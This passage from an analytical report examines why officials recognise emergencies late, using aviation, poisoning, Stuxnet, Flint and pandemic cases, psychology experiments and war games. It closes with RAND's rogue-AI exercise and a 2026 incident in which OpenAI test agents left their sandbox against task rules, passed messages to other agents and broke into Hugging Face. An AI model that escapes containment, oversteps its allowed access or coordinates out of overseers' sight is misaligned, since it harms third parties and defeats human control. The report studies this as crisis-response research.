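The FAA could ground the aircraft without knowing the cause of the accidents. In the grounding order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), Elwell relied on a law that lets the administrator issue immediate orders in an air-safety emergency. His stated reason was that similarities between the accidents warranted investigating "the possibility of a shared cause". The US therefore also acted on a suspicion, but one based on flight paths and wreckage, while China's was based on the age of the aircraft and the phase of flight.

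China's evidence was weaker but not negligible. Crashes often happen soon after take-off, so it meant little that both of these did. Two fatal crashes in under five months, in a fleet of a few hundred new aircraft, were much stronger evidence.

Elwell told reporters that the FAA had been "resolute" in not acting until it had data, according to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019). Wallace reported for CNN, in *FAA headquarters initially overrode its own engineers' 737 Max grounding recommendation*, that the inspector general found waiting for data consistent with the FAA's typical processes but called those processes outdated. Wallace and AP both described headquarters overriding its engineers, while AVweb described a delay to get better data. The inspector general's findings support both descriptions, since managers turned down a recommendation because they wanted data.

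The three-day wait probably did little harm. If the whole fleet had a 25% chance of a crash in 60 days, the chance in three days was about 1.4%, and it fell further once other countries had grounded most of the aircraft. American airlines operated 74 of the 387 aircraft. The more harmful delay was the four months between the crashes, when the FAA knew about the software and relied on pilots to cope with it.

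But the FAA could not have known on 11 March that the data would take only two more days. If the aircraft had crashed into deep water, the wait could have lasted weeks, and a policy of waiting for data puts no limit on the delay.

Investigators still disagree about why the sensor failed. The Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault, but the US NTSB, which investigates transport accidents, argued in comments on their final report that a bird had probably knocked off part of the sensor. Regulators did not need to settle this before grounding the aircraft, because MCAS would have reacted to the false reading in the same way in either case.

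### The Oregon salad bars

In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, who had built a commune in Wasco County, Oregon, wanted to win control of the county government. On 29 August two county commissioners visited the commune and drank water that its members gave them. Both fell ill and one needed hospital treatment, but taken alone the incident looked like two ordinary stomach upsets.

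The public first noticed harm in September, when people who had eaten at restaurants in The Dalles, the county's largest town, began reporting food poisoning. Health officials eventually counted 751 cases of salmonella in two waves, none of them fatal.

Officials considered sabotage but thought it unlikely, because nobody had claimed responsibility and they knew of no similar attack in the United States. Some restaurant workers had also fallen ill, which fitted the usual explanation that infected food handlers had spread the bacteria. But the restaurants had no common supplier, food or water source that could account for the outbreak, so this explanation required the same lapse in hygiene at ten restaurants at about the same time.

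The first explanation stood for about a year, until Rajneesh publicly accused former aides of the poisoning in September 1985. Investigators then searched the commune and found a salmonella strain in its laboratory that matched the outbreak strain.

The emergency measure came long before the cause was recognised. Restaurants closed their salad bars in late September 1984, after health officials traced the illness to them, and the outbreak soon ended. Closing the salad bars made sense whether a careless cook or a poisoner was responsible, much as closing the wells does in the solvent example. But the mistaken attribution left the culprits free, and in 1985 some commune members plotted to murder the chief federal prosecutor in Oregon.

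### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was malicious software that damaged centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. Journalists and researchers widely attribute it to the United States and Israel. It changed the speed of the centrifuges and sent recordings of normal readings to the control room, so operators saw nothing wrong on their screens while the machines failed.

The first sign was broken equipment. International inspectors were counting the centrifuges at Natanz, and around the beginning of 2010 Iran removed roughly 1,000 of about 9,000. A few inspectors and plant staff could see this, but it had an obvious innocent explanation, because Iran's centrifuges were an old, unreliable design and often broke on their own. Bad parts or careless installation could also have explained the losses.

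In June 2010 a small antivirus company in Belarus examined a customer's computers in Iran, which kept restarting, and found software it had not seen before. Security researchers in several countries then worked out that it targeted industrial controllers, and by November they had established that it looked for motors running at speeds typical of centrifuges. On 29 November President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that software had caused problems in some centrifuges.

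Iran is not known to have declared an emergency over the attack. It briefly stopped enriching uranium at Natanz that November without publicly explaining why. Iranian engineers may have suspected sabotage earlier than anyone has disclosed, since Iran never published an inquiry. This is the only case here in which the attackers designed the damage to look like ordinary faults, and it is reasonable to think that this delayed recognition by months.

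### The Flint water crisis

On 25 April 2014 the city of Flint, Michigan, then run by a state-appointed manager, stopped buying water from Detroit and began drawing it from the Flint River. State regulators did not require the city to add chemicals that prevent corrosion. The river water corroded old pipes and released lead, which damages children's brains.

Within weeks residents were complaining about the water's colour and smell, and some reported rashes. In October 2014 General Motors stopped using the water at its local engine plant because it was corroding parts. The discolouration came from rust and seemed to be only a nuisance. The dangerous contaminant was lead, which does not discolour water and had to be detected by a laboratory test.

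Officials attributed the water's colour to old iron pipes and insisted that the water met federal standards. When one family's tap water showed very high lead, they pointed to the family's own plumbing. In 2015, state officials left two high samples out of the city's official lead test, which brought the result below the level that required action. That July, a state spokesman told residents worried about lead that they could "relax".

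In Flint, Michigan, outsiders produced most of the evidence that changed officials' minds. A specialist at the federal Environmental Protection Agency warned about the missing corrosion treatment in a June 2015 memo, and Virginia Tech researchers tested tap water from hundreds of homes that summer. On 24 September Mona Hanna-Attisha, a local paediatrician, announced that the share of young children with high lead levels in their blood had risen sharply since the city switched its water source. State officials disputed her figures at first but accepted them about a week later.

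Genesee County declared a public health emergency on 1 October 2015, more than 17 months after Flint began drawing its water from the Flint River. The city returned to Detroit's water on 16 October. Michigan's governor did not declare a state emergency until 5 January 2016, and President Obama declared a federal one on 16 January. Because the city had already stopped using the river, the state and federal declarations could bring bottled water, filters and money but could not prevent the earlier exposure.

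Like closing the salad bars, returning to Detroit's water would have worked whatever the cause. Flint's officials could have done so at any time, but the option did not appeal to them because it was expensive and would have meant admitting that the switch had failed.

### Two WHO declarations

In the 2014 Ebola and 2020 COVID-19 outbreaks, WHO knew the cause weeks or months before it declared an emergency, and the dispute was about the scale of the outbreaks.

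The Ebola outbreak probably began in December 2013 with the death of a small child in a village in Guinea. More deaths followed in nearby towns, and health workers suspected cholera and other diseases common in the region. A French laboratory identified Ebola in March 2014, and WHO announced the outbreak on 23 March.

The disagreement was then about the outbreak's size. At the end of March the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières called its geographic spread unprecedented, and a WHO spokesman publicly disagreed. Earlier Ebola outbreaks had been small and ended within months. Reported cases in Guinea fell during the spring, which seemed to support the reassuring view. In June the charity declared the epidemic out of control. Internal emails later made public show that WHO officials discussed an emergency declaration that month, and that some worried it could harm the affected countries.

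Ebola is the clearest sign that knowing the cause of an outbreak is not enough to prompt emergency action. Officials knew the cause when the outbreak was first announced in March, but WHO's Director-General did not declare an international emergency until 8 August, 138 days later. The declaration followed a rise in cases and the spread of the disease to new countries, rather than any new discovery. By 4 August, countries had reported 1,711 cases and 932 deaths. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people.

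Chinese scientists identified the cause of COVID-19, a new coronavirus, about a week after officials reported the Wuhan cluster. For most of January, experts disputed how easily the virus spread between people, and a Chinese government expert confirmed on 20 January that it was spreading between people. WHO's advisory committee met on 22 and 23 January and split on whether the outbreak was an international emergency. China closed off Wuhan on 23 January without waiting for WHO's decision.

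The WHO Director-General declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020, when WHO knew of about 7,800 cases, fewer than 100 of them outside China. An independent panel that reviewed the response in 2021 thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January. Cases were doubling within a week, so they could more than double in those eight days. However, governments mostly waited until March to act, so an earlier declaration may not have changed much.

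### The second plane on September 11

On 11 September 2001, air traffic controllers in Boston knew by about 8.25 am that American Airlines Flight 11 had been hijacked, but hardly anyone else did. When the plane hit the North Tower of the World Trade Center at 8.46, many television viewers thought it was an accident. At first, so did President Bush, whose aides had described a small plane. The ambiguity lasted 17 minutes, until a second plane hit the South Tower at 9.03.

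At 9.03 a second airliner hit the South Tower on live television. Two such accidents in 17 minutes were not credible, even without an investigation. The FAA stopped all take-offs nationwide at about 9.25. At about 9.45, after a third plane had hit the Pentagon, it ordered every civilian aircraft in US airspace to land.

The FAA took three and a half days to ground the 737 MAX after its second crash in 2019, a decision that covered 74 American aircraft. In 2001 it had shut down the entire industry without knowing who the hijackers were, how many more there might be or what they wanted. The two 737 MAX crashes could have been a coincidence, since they happened five months apart on different continents. Coincidence was not a plausible explanation in 2001, when two planes crashed in the same city within minutes of each other. That attack was also still going on, so every minute of delay could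 plainly cost lives.

### Sorting the cases

Visibility and attribution changed as each case went on. The table gives the position while officials were still deciding what to do.

| Case | What outsiders could see | What officials knew about the cause | Time to emergency action |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 11 | Everything, live | Deliberate attack, after the second impact | About 40 minutes to the landing order |
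| 737 MAX, first crash | 189 deaths | The software's role, but not how often pilots would fail | 9 days to the pilot directive, 135 to the US grounding |
| Oregon salad bars | Hundreds of people ill | The wrong cause, but the right source | About a week after the first reports |
| Flint | Discoloured water, but not lead | The wrong cause, for most of the period | 17 months to the county's declaration |
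| Stuxnet | Almost nothing | Probably the wrong cause | No known declaration |
| Ebola, 2014 | Little outside West Africa | The virus, but not the scale | 138 days after WHO's announcement |
| COVID-19 | Little outside Wuhan at first | The virus, but not how easily it spread | 30 days after China's report |

Officials took their most drastic step fastest when the harm was easy to see and its cause was well understood. Knowing the cause was not enough to make them act quickly. With both Ebola and the FAA's December 2018 estimate, specialists understood the mechanism, but most of the predicted deaths had not happened yet. In Oregon, the harm was easy to see but its cause was poorly understood, and officials acted quickly because the measure was cheap and worked whatever the cause. Officials were slowest when the serious harm was hard to see and they had a plausible, harmless explanation for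 what they could see.

The cost of acting could explain much of the pattern instead. Closing a salad bar is much easier than grounding a fleet of aircraft, and the FAA sent a notice to pilots well before it grounded the planes. Politics mattered too, since Flint's officials, unlike the Oregon health department, were defending their own decision. Seven cases are too few to separate these influences.

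This list would look different if it included more cases in which regulators acted before they knew the cause. In January 2013 the FAA grounded the Boeing 787, then a new jet, nine days after a battery fire on a parked aircraft in Boston and within a day of a second battery failure in Japan. The FAA acted because it could see which component was failing, although nobody had died and investigators had not found out why the batteries were overheating. A researcher looking for slow recognition would not pick this case, though it involved the same agency and manufacturer as the MAX.

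Hindsight also distorts these cases, because investigators already knew which signs had mattered. The FAA reviews many safety problems each year, and the December 2018 estimate looks like an obvious warning partly because a crash followed. Nobody has published a count of equally worrying estimates that no crash followed. Similar crashes can also be unrelated. Malaysia Airlines lost two Boeing 777s within five months in 2014. The first disappeared over the ocean, and a missile shot down the second over Ukraine. Grounding the 777 after the first loss would not have addressed the cause of the second.

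It is harder to argue that a cause was clear only in hindsight when people gave specific warnings at the time. Flint's residents, the Seattle engineers and Médecins Sans Frontières all raised the alarm before the officials in charge did. In Flint and at Natanz, most of the evidence that established the cause came from people outside the organisation responsible for the problem, and in Oregon recognition of the cause began with an accusation from the head of the commune. That is partly because a responsible organisation has something to lose if the cause is found. Recognition therefore depended on outsiders being able to get a water sample or a copy of the software.

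## Experiments and crisis exercises on ambiguous threats

The 737 MAX, Flint and the other cases differ in cost, politics and kind of harm, so they cannot show which difference slowed officials down. An experimenter can change one feature of a situation, keep the rest the same and compare what people do, but the participants are usually volunteers who lose little by deciding badly. Crisis exercises put people who hold or have held senior jobs into an invented emergency. These participants' decisions are closer to real ones, but organisers seldom run an exercise more than a few times, and they decide in advance what caused the emergency.

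### Smoke in a waiting room

In 1968 the American psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley tested whether people react differently to an ambiguous sign of danger when others are present. According to a textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, participants filled in a questionnaire in a small room, either alone or with two other people. After a few minutes the experimenters let white smoke in through a wall vent and watched through a one-way mirror as it thickened.

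Of the people who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When participants were with two of the experimenters' assistants, who had been told to ignore the smoke, only 10% reported it. In another version, all three people were real participants. If each had behaved like someone alone, at least one would have reported the smoke in 98% of the groups (1 − 0.25³), but someone did so in only 38%.

The samples were small. The 10% is one person out of ten, and the 38% is three groups out of eight. Even so, the gap between 10% and 75% is too wide to be due to chance.

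People who had stayed in the room said afterwards that they had taken the smoke for steam or air-conditioning vapour. Latané and Darley thought that each person had looked at the others to work out what the smoke meant, seen them sitting calmly and concluded that it was harmless. Two calm colleagues look like two pieces of evidence that nothing is wrong, even if neither knows more about the smoke than the person watching them.

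People can also hold back when they understand the danger. In a companion experiment, described in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968), each participant overheard what sounded like an epileptic seizure. Some believed that only they could hear it, while others believed that one or four unseen people could hear it too. Participants were slower to report the seizure when they believed more people were listening. They could not see anyone else staying calm, so the more likely explanation is that each felt less responsible. Both effects could occur in a government when several agencies receive the same worrying report.

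Later research supports the finding mainly for unclear situations. In 1972 the psychologists Russell Clark and Larry Word had a maintenance man stage a fall within earshot of participants. Everyone went to help when he cried out in pain, but most did not when they heard only the crash. In 2011 Peter Fischer and colleagues pooled several decades of such experiments and found that people helped less when others were present, but that the difference shrank when the situation was clearly dangerous.

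According to the podcast Skeptoid, researchers who studied videos of real fights and arguments in public places in three countries found that at least one bystander stepped in about 90% of the time, and that this was most likely where the most people were around. This doesn't necessarily refute Latané and Darley, because a large crowd can make it more likely that somebody helps even if each person in it is less likely to. A fight is also much easier to interpret than smoke from a vent.

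The participants in the smoke experiment had no duty to report anything and may have assumed that the experimenters had the room under control. A safety inspector does have a duty to report, but a false alarm may damage the inspector's career, while a student would only have been embarrassed.

### Signs that become rarer or more common

An official who watches for trouble for years also needs to keep a steady standard for what counts as trouble. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, tested whether people can do this with something as simple as a colour. They showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades between purple and blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. The share of dots from the blue half of the range stayed at 50% for about half the students and fell in steps to 6% for the others.

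As blue dots became rare, students started to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. This happened even when the experimenters warned them that blue dots would become less common. It also happened when the experimenters told students to be consistent and offered $10 to the five most consistent, though they estimated that the payment made the shift somewhat smaller. The experimenters found the same pattern when 48 students judged whether faces looked threatening, and when others decided whether proposed scientific studies were unethical.

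If regulators behave like this, an agency that has eliminated fatal accidents would begin to treat small faults as serious, and its recognition threshold would fall. But Levari and colleagues also ran the dot experiment in reverse, raising the share of blue dots from 6% to 50%, and the students became less willing to call an in-between dot blue. This result is more worrying for a creeping crisis because it suggests that each odd incident may look more ordinary as odd incidents become common.

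The direction of the shift depends on whether people find out if they were right. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot experiment online and analysed the answers of 51 people. Without feedback, people's idea of blue widened as before. When the computer told people after every dot whether their answer was correct, the effect reversed, and they called fewer dots blue once blue dots were rare. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who get feedback notice that more and more of their mistakes are false alarms, and become stricter to avoid them.

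Training does not remove this strictness. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked medical professionals and novices to pick out abnormal white blood cells, which can be a sign of leukaemia. With feedback, both groups became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal when abnormal cells became rare, though the experts changed less. Without feedback, there was little or no shift. They note from earlier work that people who know a target is rare become stricter even without feedback. They regard this strictness as the more consistent finding and the widening that Levari found as weaker. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* does report a widening in what people count as mental illness, but the effects are small.

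Some strictness is reasonable. Suppose an airport scanner shows a shape that is ten times as likely to appear in a bag with a weapon as in one without. The chance that this bag contains a weapon is 91% if half of all bags do, but 17% if only 2% do. Screeners should therefore require a clearer image when weapons are rare, but they should still open a bag with a 17% chance of containing one, because missing a weapon is far worse than opening a harmless bag.

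Most emergency officials are probably closer to the strict group. They know that catastrophes are rare, and they soon hear about their false alarms, but a problem they wrongly dismissed may not come to light for years, or ever. Participants in these experiments, by contrast, got feedback on every answer. Lopsided feedback like the officials' would probably make people stricter still, but none of these experiments tested this.

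### Gradual change and yes-or-no outcomes

How people present a slow change also affects how serious it looks. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of graph. In an account for Springer Nature Communities' *Informing the Boiling Frog*, they describe showing people data about a fictional town. One graph showed the temperature for each year, and the other showed only whether the town's lake had frozen. They generated the two data sets with equally strong trends over time.

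People who saw the lake graph thought climate change had affected the town more. They also thought the temperature had changed more, although they had seen no temperatures. The result held when the researchers used real lakes and temperatures.

Across experiments with 799 people, Liu and colleagues estimate that seeing the lake graph raised ratings by 0.40 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.26 to 0.54. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had seen the lake graph would give the higher rating about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the graphs made no difference. This is a moderate effect on an opinion, and the participants did not have to decide anything or face the consequences of acting.

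Liu and colleagues ran follow-up experiments with 398 people and a computer model. They suggest that when a lake freezes nearly every winter and then hardly ever does, people see a sudden break between the two periods, even if the underlying change was steady. They favour this "illusion" of a sudden shift over the possibility that a frozen lake is simply easier to picture or care about than an average temperature.

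This result gives some support to the idea that sudden harm draws more attention than gradual harm, since both graphs showed the same trend and differed only in how sudden it looked. It also suggests an easy way to make a slow problem more noticeable: report how often it crosses a line that people care about. For example, a town could publish the number of days its water failed a safety test instead of the average contaminant concentration. But the same method would make a harmless trend look like a crisis if the line were arbitrary.

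### Support for retaliation when the attacker is uncertain

Political scientists have studied doubt about who caused a harm mostly through cyberattacks, because attackers can hide their identity and victims may not notice for months. *Responding to Uncertainty* (Hedgecock and Sukin, 2023) reports a survey experiment on how the public reacts. Each respondent read about an attack, and the researchers varied whether it was cyber or physical, how much damage it did, how soon it was discovered and how sure officials were about who was behind it.

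Support for retaliation fell when an attack was discovered late or the attacker's identity was in doubt, and this covertness had a larger effect than anything else the researchers varied. Covert physical attacks also drew less support for retaliation, so the public's caution is not specific to cyberattacks. The amount of damage made no detectable difference, but that result is less secure because Hedgecock and Sukin cite earlier surveys that found support for retaliating against cyberattacks that caused casualties.

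After a long recognition lag, the decisive period may have passed by the time officials find the problem. If the effect of late discovery carries over, they may also have less public support for drastic action.

Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) surveyed cadets at the US Military Academy for a follow-up study, *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*. They separated uncertainty from deniability, which means that an attacker can deny responsibility even if everyone knows who did it. For example, Russia denied sending the unmarked soldiers who appeared in Ukraine, although there was little doubt that it had. Cadets were more likely to escalate after a deniable attack, but they chose milder responses.

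This is less contradictory than it sounds, because escalation means going further than the attacker did. Suppose severity runs from 1 to 10. A level 4 response to a deniable level 2 attack is escalation, but a level 7 response to an open level 8 attack is not, although it does far more harm. The cadets seem to have wanted to discourage further attacks without starting a war.

These experiments are about punishing someone, which requires a target. Protective measures, such as closing the wells in the solvent example, often don't require one, and nothing in the experiments suggests that the public would oppose them because of doubt about the culprit. The findings probably apply best to crises in which officials suspect a hostile government and are considering force.

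### Three war games about cyberattacks

*A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri, 2025) reports the results of three war games that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, ran to see how senior officials would handle a deadly cyberattack. Experts from government, industry, universities and think tanks played cabinet members at a meeting of the Principals Committee, the top officials who advise the president on national security. At the end of each game, the organisers asked whether the country was at war.

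| Suspected attacker | Harm | What players knew about the attacker | Response that players favoured | "At war?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Winter blackouts, a few indirect deaths | Two private firms disagreed, and the National Security Agency had reached no finding | Tentative and limited | 6 of 10 said yes |
| China | Poisoned tap water in Chicago, deaths in the tens | Intelligence agencies had low confidence that it was China | A cyberattack in return, while preparing to defend Taiwan | 9 of 11 said yes |
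| Iran | Hoover Dam breached, thousands of deaths | Intelligence agencies had high confidence that it was Iran | Military strikes at once | 8 of 9 said yes |

Harding and colleagues found that players responded more slowly and tentatively the less sure they were that a government was responsible. In the Russia and China games, doubt about who had attacked kept them from retaliating quickly. One player wanted to punish the attacker without escalating but said, "we are not sure who to impose costs against". Another said they had to "hurry up and wait". Some players in the Russia game were ready to name Russia publicly without proof because they thought waiting would look weak. Others asked how they could justify to allies the use of force.

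The Russia group faced another obstacle besides attribution. Players with cyber expertise told it that the United States had no suitable counterattack ready and that preparing one would probably take weeks. Identifying the attacker with certainty would not have made one available sooner.

The players also discounted indirect deaths. In the Russia game, patients died because hospitals lost power. When one player reminded the group that people had died, the player acting as treasury secretary dismissed the deaths as indirect. Harding and colleagues assume that officials would see a bomb that killed a dozen people in Chicago as an act of war. Visibility may therefore depend on how directly an event causes harm, as well as on how many people it harms.

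In the China game, thousands of people in Chicago had been poisoned, but the players mostly discussed Taiwan, which China was blockading. The word "Taiwan" appears 50 times in the transcript and "Chicago" 11 times. The focus on Taiwan is understandable, since an invasion could have led to a much larger war, but it is also an example of a familiar military crisis crowding out a less familiar one, much as Jones and Baumgartner would expect of people with limited attention.

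The three games cannot show how much attribution mattered by itself. The Iran game had the clearest attacker, but also the most deaths and the weakest opponent, and any of these could explain why players chose military strikes. Harding and colleagues acknowledge this and say they would need 30 to 40 games to separate the factors. The votes are also too few to mean much. If the nine Iran players and the ten Russia players had all been equally likely to vote yes, a gap this large in the same direction would still occur by chance nearly one time in five. The players had just debated the question with one another, so their votes were not independent.

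In January 2026 Emily Harding, who led the project, told a House subcommittee that the games had revealed the "likely disastrous confusion" of a conflict that begins with cyberattacks (Harding 2026, *Defense through Offense*). She did not repeat the caution about having run only three games. She recommended that the United States announce in advance that it will assume any cyberattack on critical infrastructure is meant to be destructive, and will respond accordingly.

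Such a policy would save time arguing about intent, which most players thought was irrelevant. It would not tell officials who the attacker was, and it assumes that someone attacked deliberately. If the cause were an accident, or software that nobody controlled, officials who followed the policy could retaliate against a country that had done nothing.

### RAND's "Robot Insurgency"

RAND, an American research organisation, built that possibility into an exercise called "Robot Insurgency", which it ran four times over two months starting in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The scenario was set in late 2025 or early 2026, and each run took two hours and needed no preparation. Players again acted as members of the Principals Committee, with a facilitator as the national security adviser. They heard a briefing from an expert, asked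 questions, discussed the options and agreed on advice for the president. Notetakers recorded the discussion, and RAND analysts later looked for the issues that the decisions had depended on.

The groups had very different experience:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior officials | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
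| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| All players | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Only 17 of the 50 players had worked in government at these levels, and 11 of those 17 were in the last run. The officials came from the intelligence agencies and from departments including State, Treasury and Commerce, and some had been deputy secretaries. The other three runs mostly show how policy analysts reason when they play officials. Where Smith and colleagues report agreement among players in all four runs, it at least holds across groups with different backgrounds.

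#### Before anyone knew the attacker

In the first turn, players learned that a large cyberattack had struck the United States. It had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power, and 26 people had died in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks. Nobody told the players who was responsible.

All four groups tried to work out who was behind the attack, because their preferred response depended on it. If China had done it, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to move quickly to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If an AI system was acting on its own, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the system spread. It would be hard for the United States to mobilise against China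 while asking for its close cooperation.

The players also looked for what they called "no-regret" options, steps worth taking regardless of who was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. These steps resemble closing the wells or the Oregon salad bars, but would be far more expensive and disruptive.

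An invented calculation shows why the incompatible options need so much more certainty than closing the wells, for which the health officer's threshold was 5%. Suppose mobilising against China would prevent $100 billion of harm if China is the attacker, but would cause $200 billion of harm if the cause is a rogue AI system, by destroying the chance of cooperation. Mobilising is worthwhile only if the probability that China did it is above 200 ÷ (100 + 200), or 67%. If approaching China for help carries the same stakes in reverse, officials should be at least 67% sure that the cause is a rogue AI system before doing so. If neither probability reaches 67%, they should stick to the no-regret options, however urgent the crisis is.

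The players said that if further attacks might be coming, they would favour more aggressive responses and preventive measures, even disruptive ones. Uncertainty about what would happen next made them want to act sooner, although not knowing who had attacked made it harder to choose a target.

The groups were less sure they could carry out even the protective measures. All four questioned whether the government could shut down vulnerable machines and control systems on a large scale. They did not know which systems were most at risk, so they started from the government's general list of critical infrastructure sectors.

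#### After the attackers turned out to be AI agents

The second turn was set a week later. Players learned that AI agents acting on their own had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

Knowing the cause changed the players' aims. Every group now wanted to cooperate internationally, including with China, and to attack the agents. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area, but no group knew how best to attack them. Many players thought an effective response might already be nearly impossible because the agents had spread so far.

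New problems arose that better attribution could not solve. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and internet systems that officials would need to coordinate a response. Two groups disagreed among themselves about what to ask of the public. Some players thought citizens might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others worried that citizens would wreck equipment the country would need for its recovery.

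#### What the players lacked

Smith and colleagues listed the capabilities that players had asked for or that their discussions implied. For attribution, the players wanted a way to analyse AI models quickly, trace an AI agent to its origin or owner, and tell an accident from a deliberate attack. Most people with the relevant skills work for private companies, so the government might need standing arrangements with AI laboratories. It would also depend on the owners of affected networks to share what they could see.

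Other requests would be useful whatever the cause of the crisis. The players wanted a way to switch off selected machines instead of all of them, which would require agreements with the companies that make and run the machines, and perhaps physical switches. They wanted secure communications, backups for systems such as finance and food, and a plan written before the crisis. They also wanted a private channel to China about rogue AI, set up in advance so that both sides would already be familiar with the problem.

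Smith and colleagues put rapid attribution first among their conclusions. The exercise only partly supports this, because no group played a version with good attribution tools. RAND plans to run such versions. Better attribution might have led the players to the right strategy a week earlier, but they would still have lacked the means to carry it out.

The designers also arranged for every player to learn the correct answer after a week, with confirmation that nobody had to question. In a real crisis, the answer might come only as a disputed assessment from one private security firm, as in the Russia game, or not at all. RAND chose the loss-of-control scenario because it wanted to study that risk, so the exercise is not evidence of how likely such an attack is. Each run also had only one facilitator-led discussion, with no comparison group that received the answer in the first turn.

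### A crisis with little visible harm

Both sets of exercises began with deaths and a large attack, so nobody had to be convinced that there was an emergency. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, simulated an earlier stage of a crisis on 8 April 2025, alongside a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes the simulation, which started with ambiguous intelligence that a leading AI laboratory might have lost control of a system. Signs of foreign interference and weaknesses in infrastructure followed, and then a report that China might have built an AI system as capable as a person at most tasks.

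Participants played American agencies, including the Central Intelligence Agency and the State Department, and foreign governments, including China's. They had to decide whether to believe the intelligence, how to contain the system and what the law allowed. One attendee, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of this, and doubted that anyone could write one that covered every possibility.

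The organisers concluded that current ways of responding to crises may not suit the speed and ambiguity of AI threats. Their account lists the questions the teams struggled with but gives no decisions, times or votes, so it is weak evidence for that conclusion. The design is still the most relevant of the three to late recognition, because participants had to judge a confidential and doubtful report before any disaster was visible. It would be useful to know how many teams would have acted at that point, and on what grounds.

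### Testing whether people notice

Players in a crisis exercise know they are in one. They have set aside two hours to think about one problem, and an expert has told them which facts matter. The RAND players did not have to pick the attack out from a hundred other reports, as FAA staff had to do with their December 2018 estimate. Exercises can therefore show how people argue about the cause of an emergency once they accept that there is one, and which tools they find missing, but they are poor evidence of whether officials would notice the emergency.

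More runs would help with the other weaknesses. Researchers writing in War on the Rocks describe using war games as experiments by running the same game many times and changing one feature. Organisers could give half the groups an assessment of who was responsible with 40% confidence, give the other half the same assessment with 90% confidence, and compare how long each group took to act. All the groups would still know that something was wrong.

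A better test of recognition would not tell participants that there is an emergency. New York City's health department came close to this between late 2015 and mid-2016, when it sent actors pretending to have symptoms of measles or MERS, a dangerous respiratory disease, into hospital emergency departments without telling the staff who met them that it was a drill. Staff masked and isolated the patient in about four-fifths of the 95 drills. They had clear instructions about which symptoms to look for, and the diseases were already known, so staff would probably do worse with a new kind of threat. A similar drill for AI failures could insert a realistic sign of trouble into an agency's ordinary incident reports and measure how long it takes to reach someone with the power to act.

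## The AI incidents of 2026 and how governments responded

In April 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology ran a crisis simulation that began with doubtful intelligence that an AI laboratory might have lost control of a system. Fifteen months later, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, did lose control of AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to take actions on their own. The agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI found out a week after the break-in had ended.

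### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups that study the risks of AI systems, published their own analysis the same day. OpenAI had asked the two groups to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Outsiders therefore rely mostly on the company for what happened in the weeks before and after. OpenAI had an interest in looking competent, though several of the facts it disclosed are unflattering.

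In May and June OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. By late June it was also using a set of problems called ExploitGym to test how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI had designed the test environment to keep agents off the internet. It ran the tests without some of the safeguards used in its public products, so that it could measure what the models could do.

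| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training left a note in a shared file store, asking other agents for a missing file | Nobody, as far as OpenAI has disclosed |
| About 26 May | Agents reached the internet against the rules of their tasks | An internal team saw some of this, and some of the messages |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged odd network activity, which came from agents in the hacking test | On-call staff, who advised that the test did not have to stop |
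| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocked out the file store, and responders found signs of an intruder with administrator rights | Security responders, whose leaders did not know about the agents' messages |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI restarted the tests, and agents were back on the internet within about a day | Nobody, as far as OpenAI has disclosed |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face over a weekend | Hugging Face, which detected an intrusion that week |
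| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in | The public, but nobody knew whose model it was |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data | Neither company saw the connection |
| 19 July | Another alert led OpenAI to start stopping its tests | OpenAI's security staff, who did not yet link it to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | The two companies compared evidence | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
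| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | Everyone |

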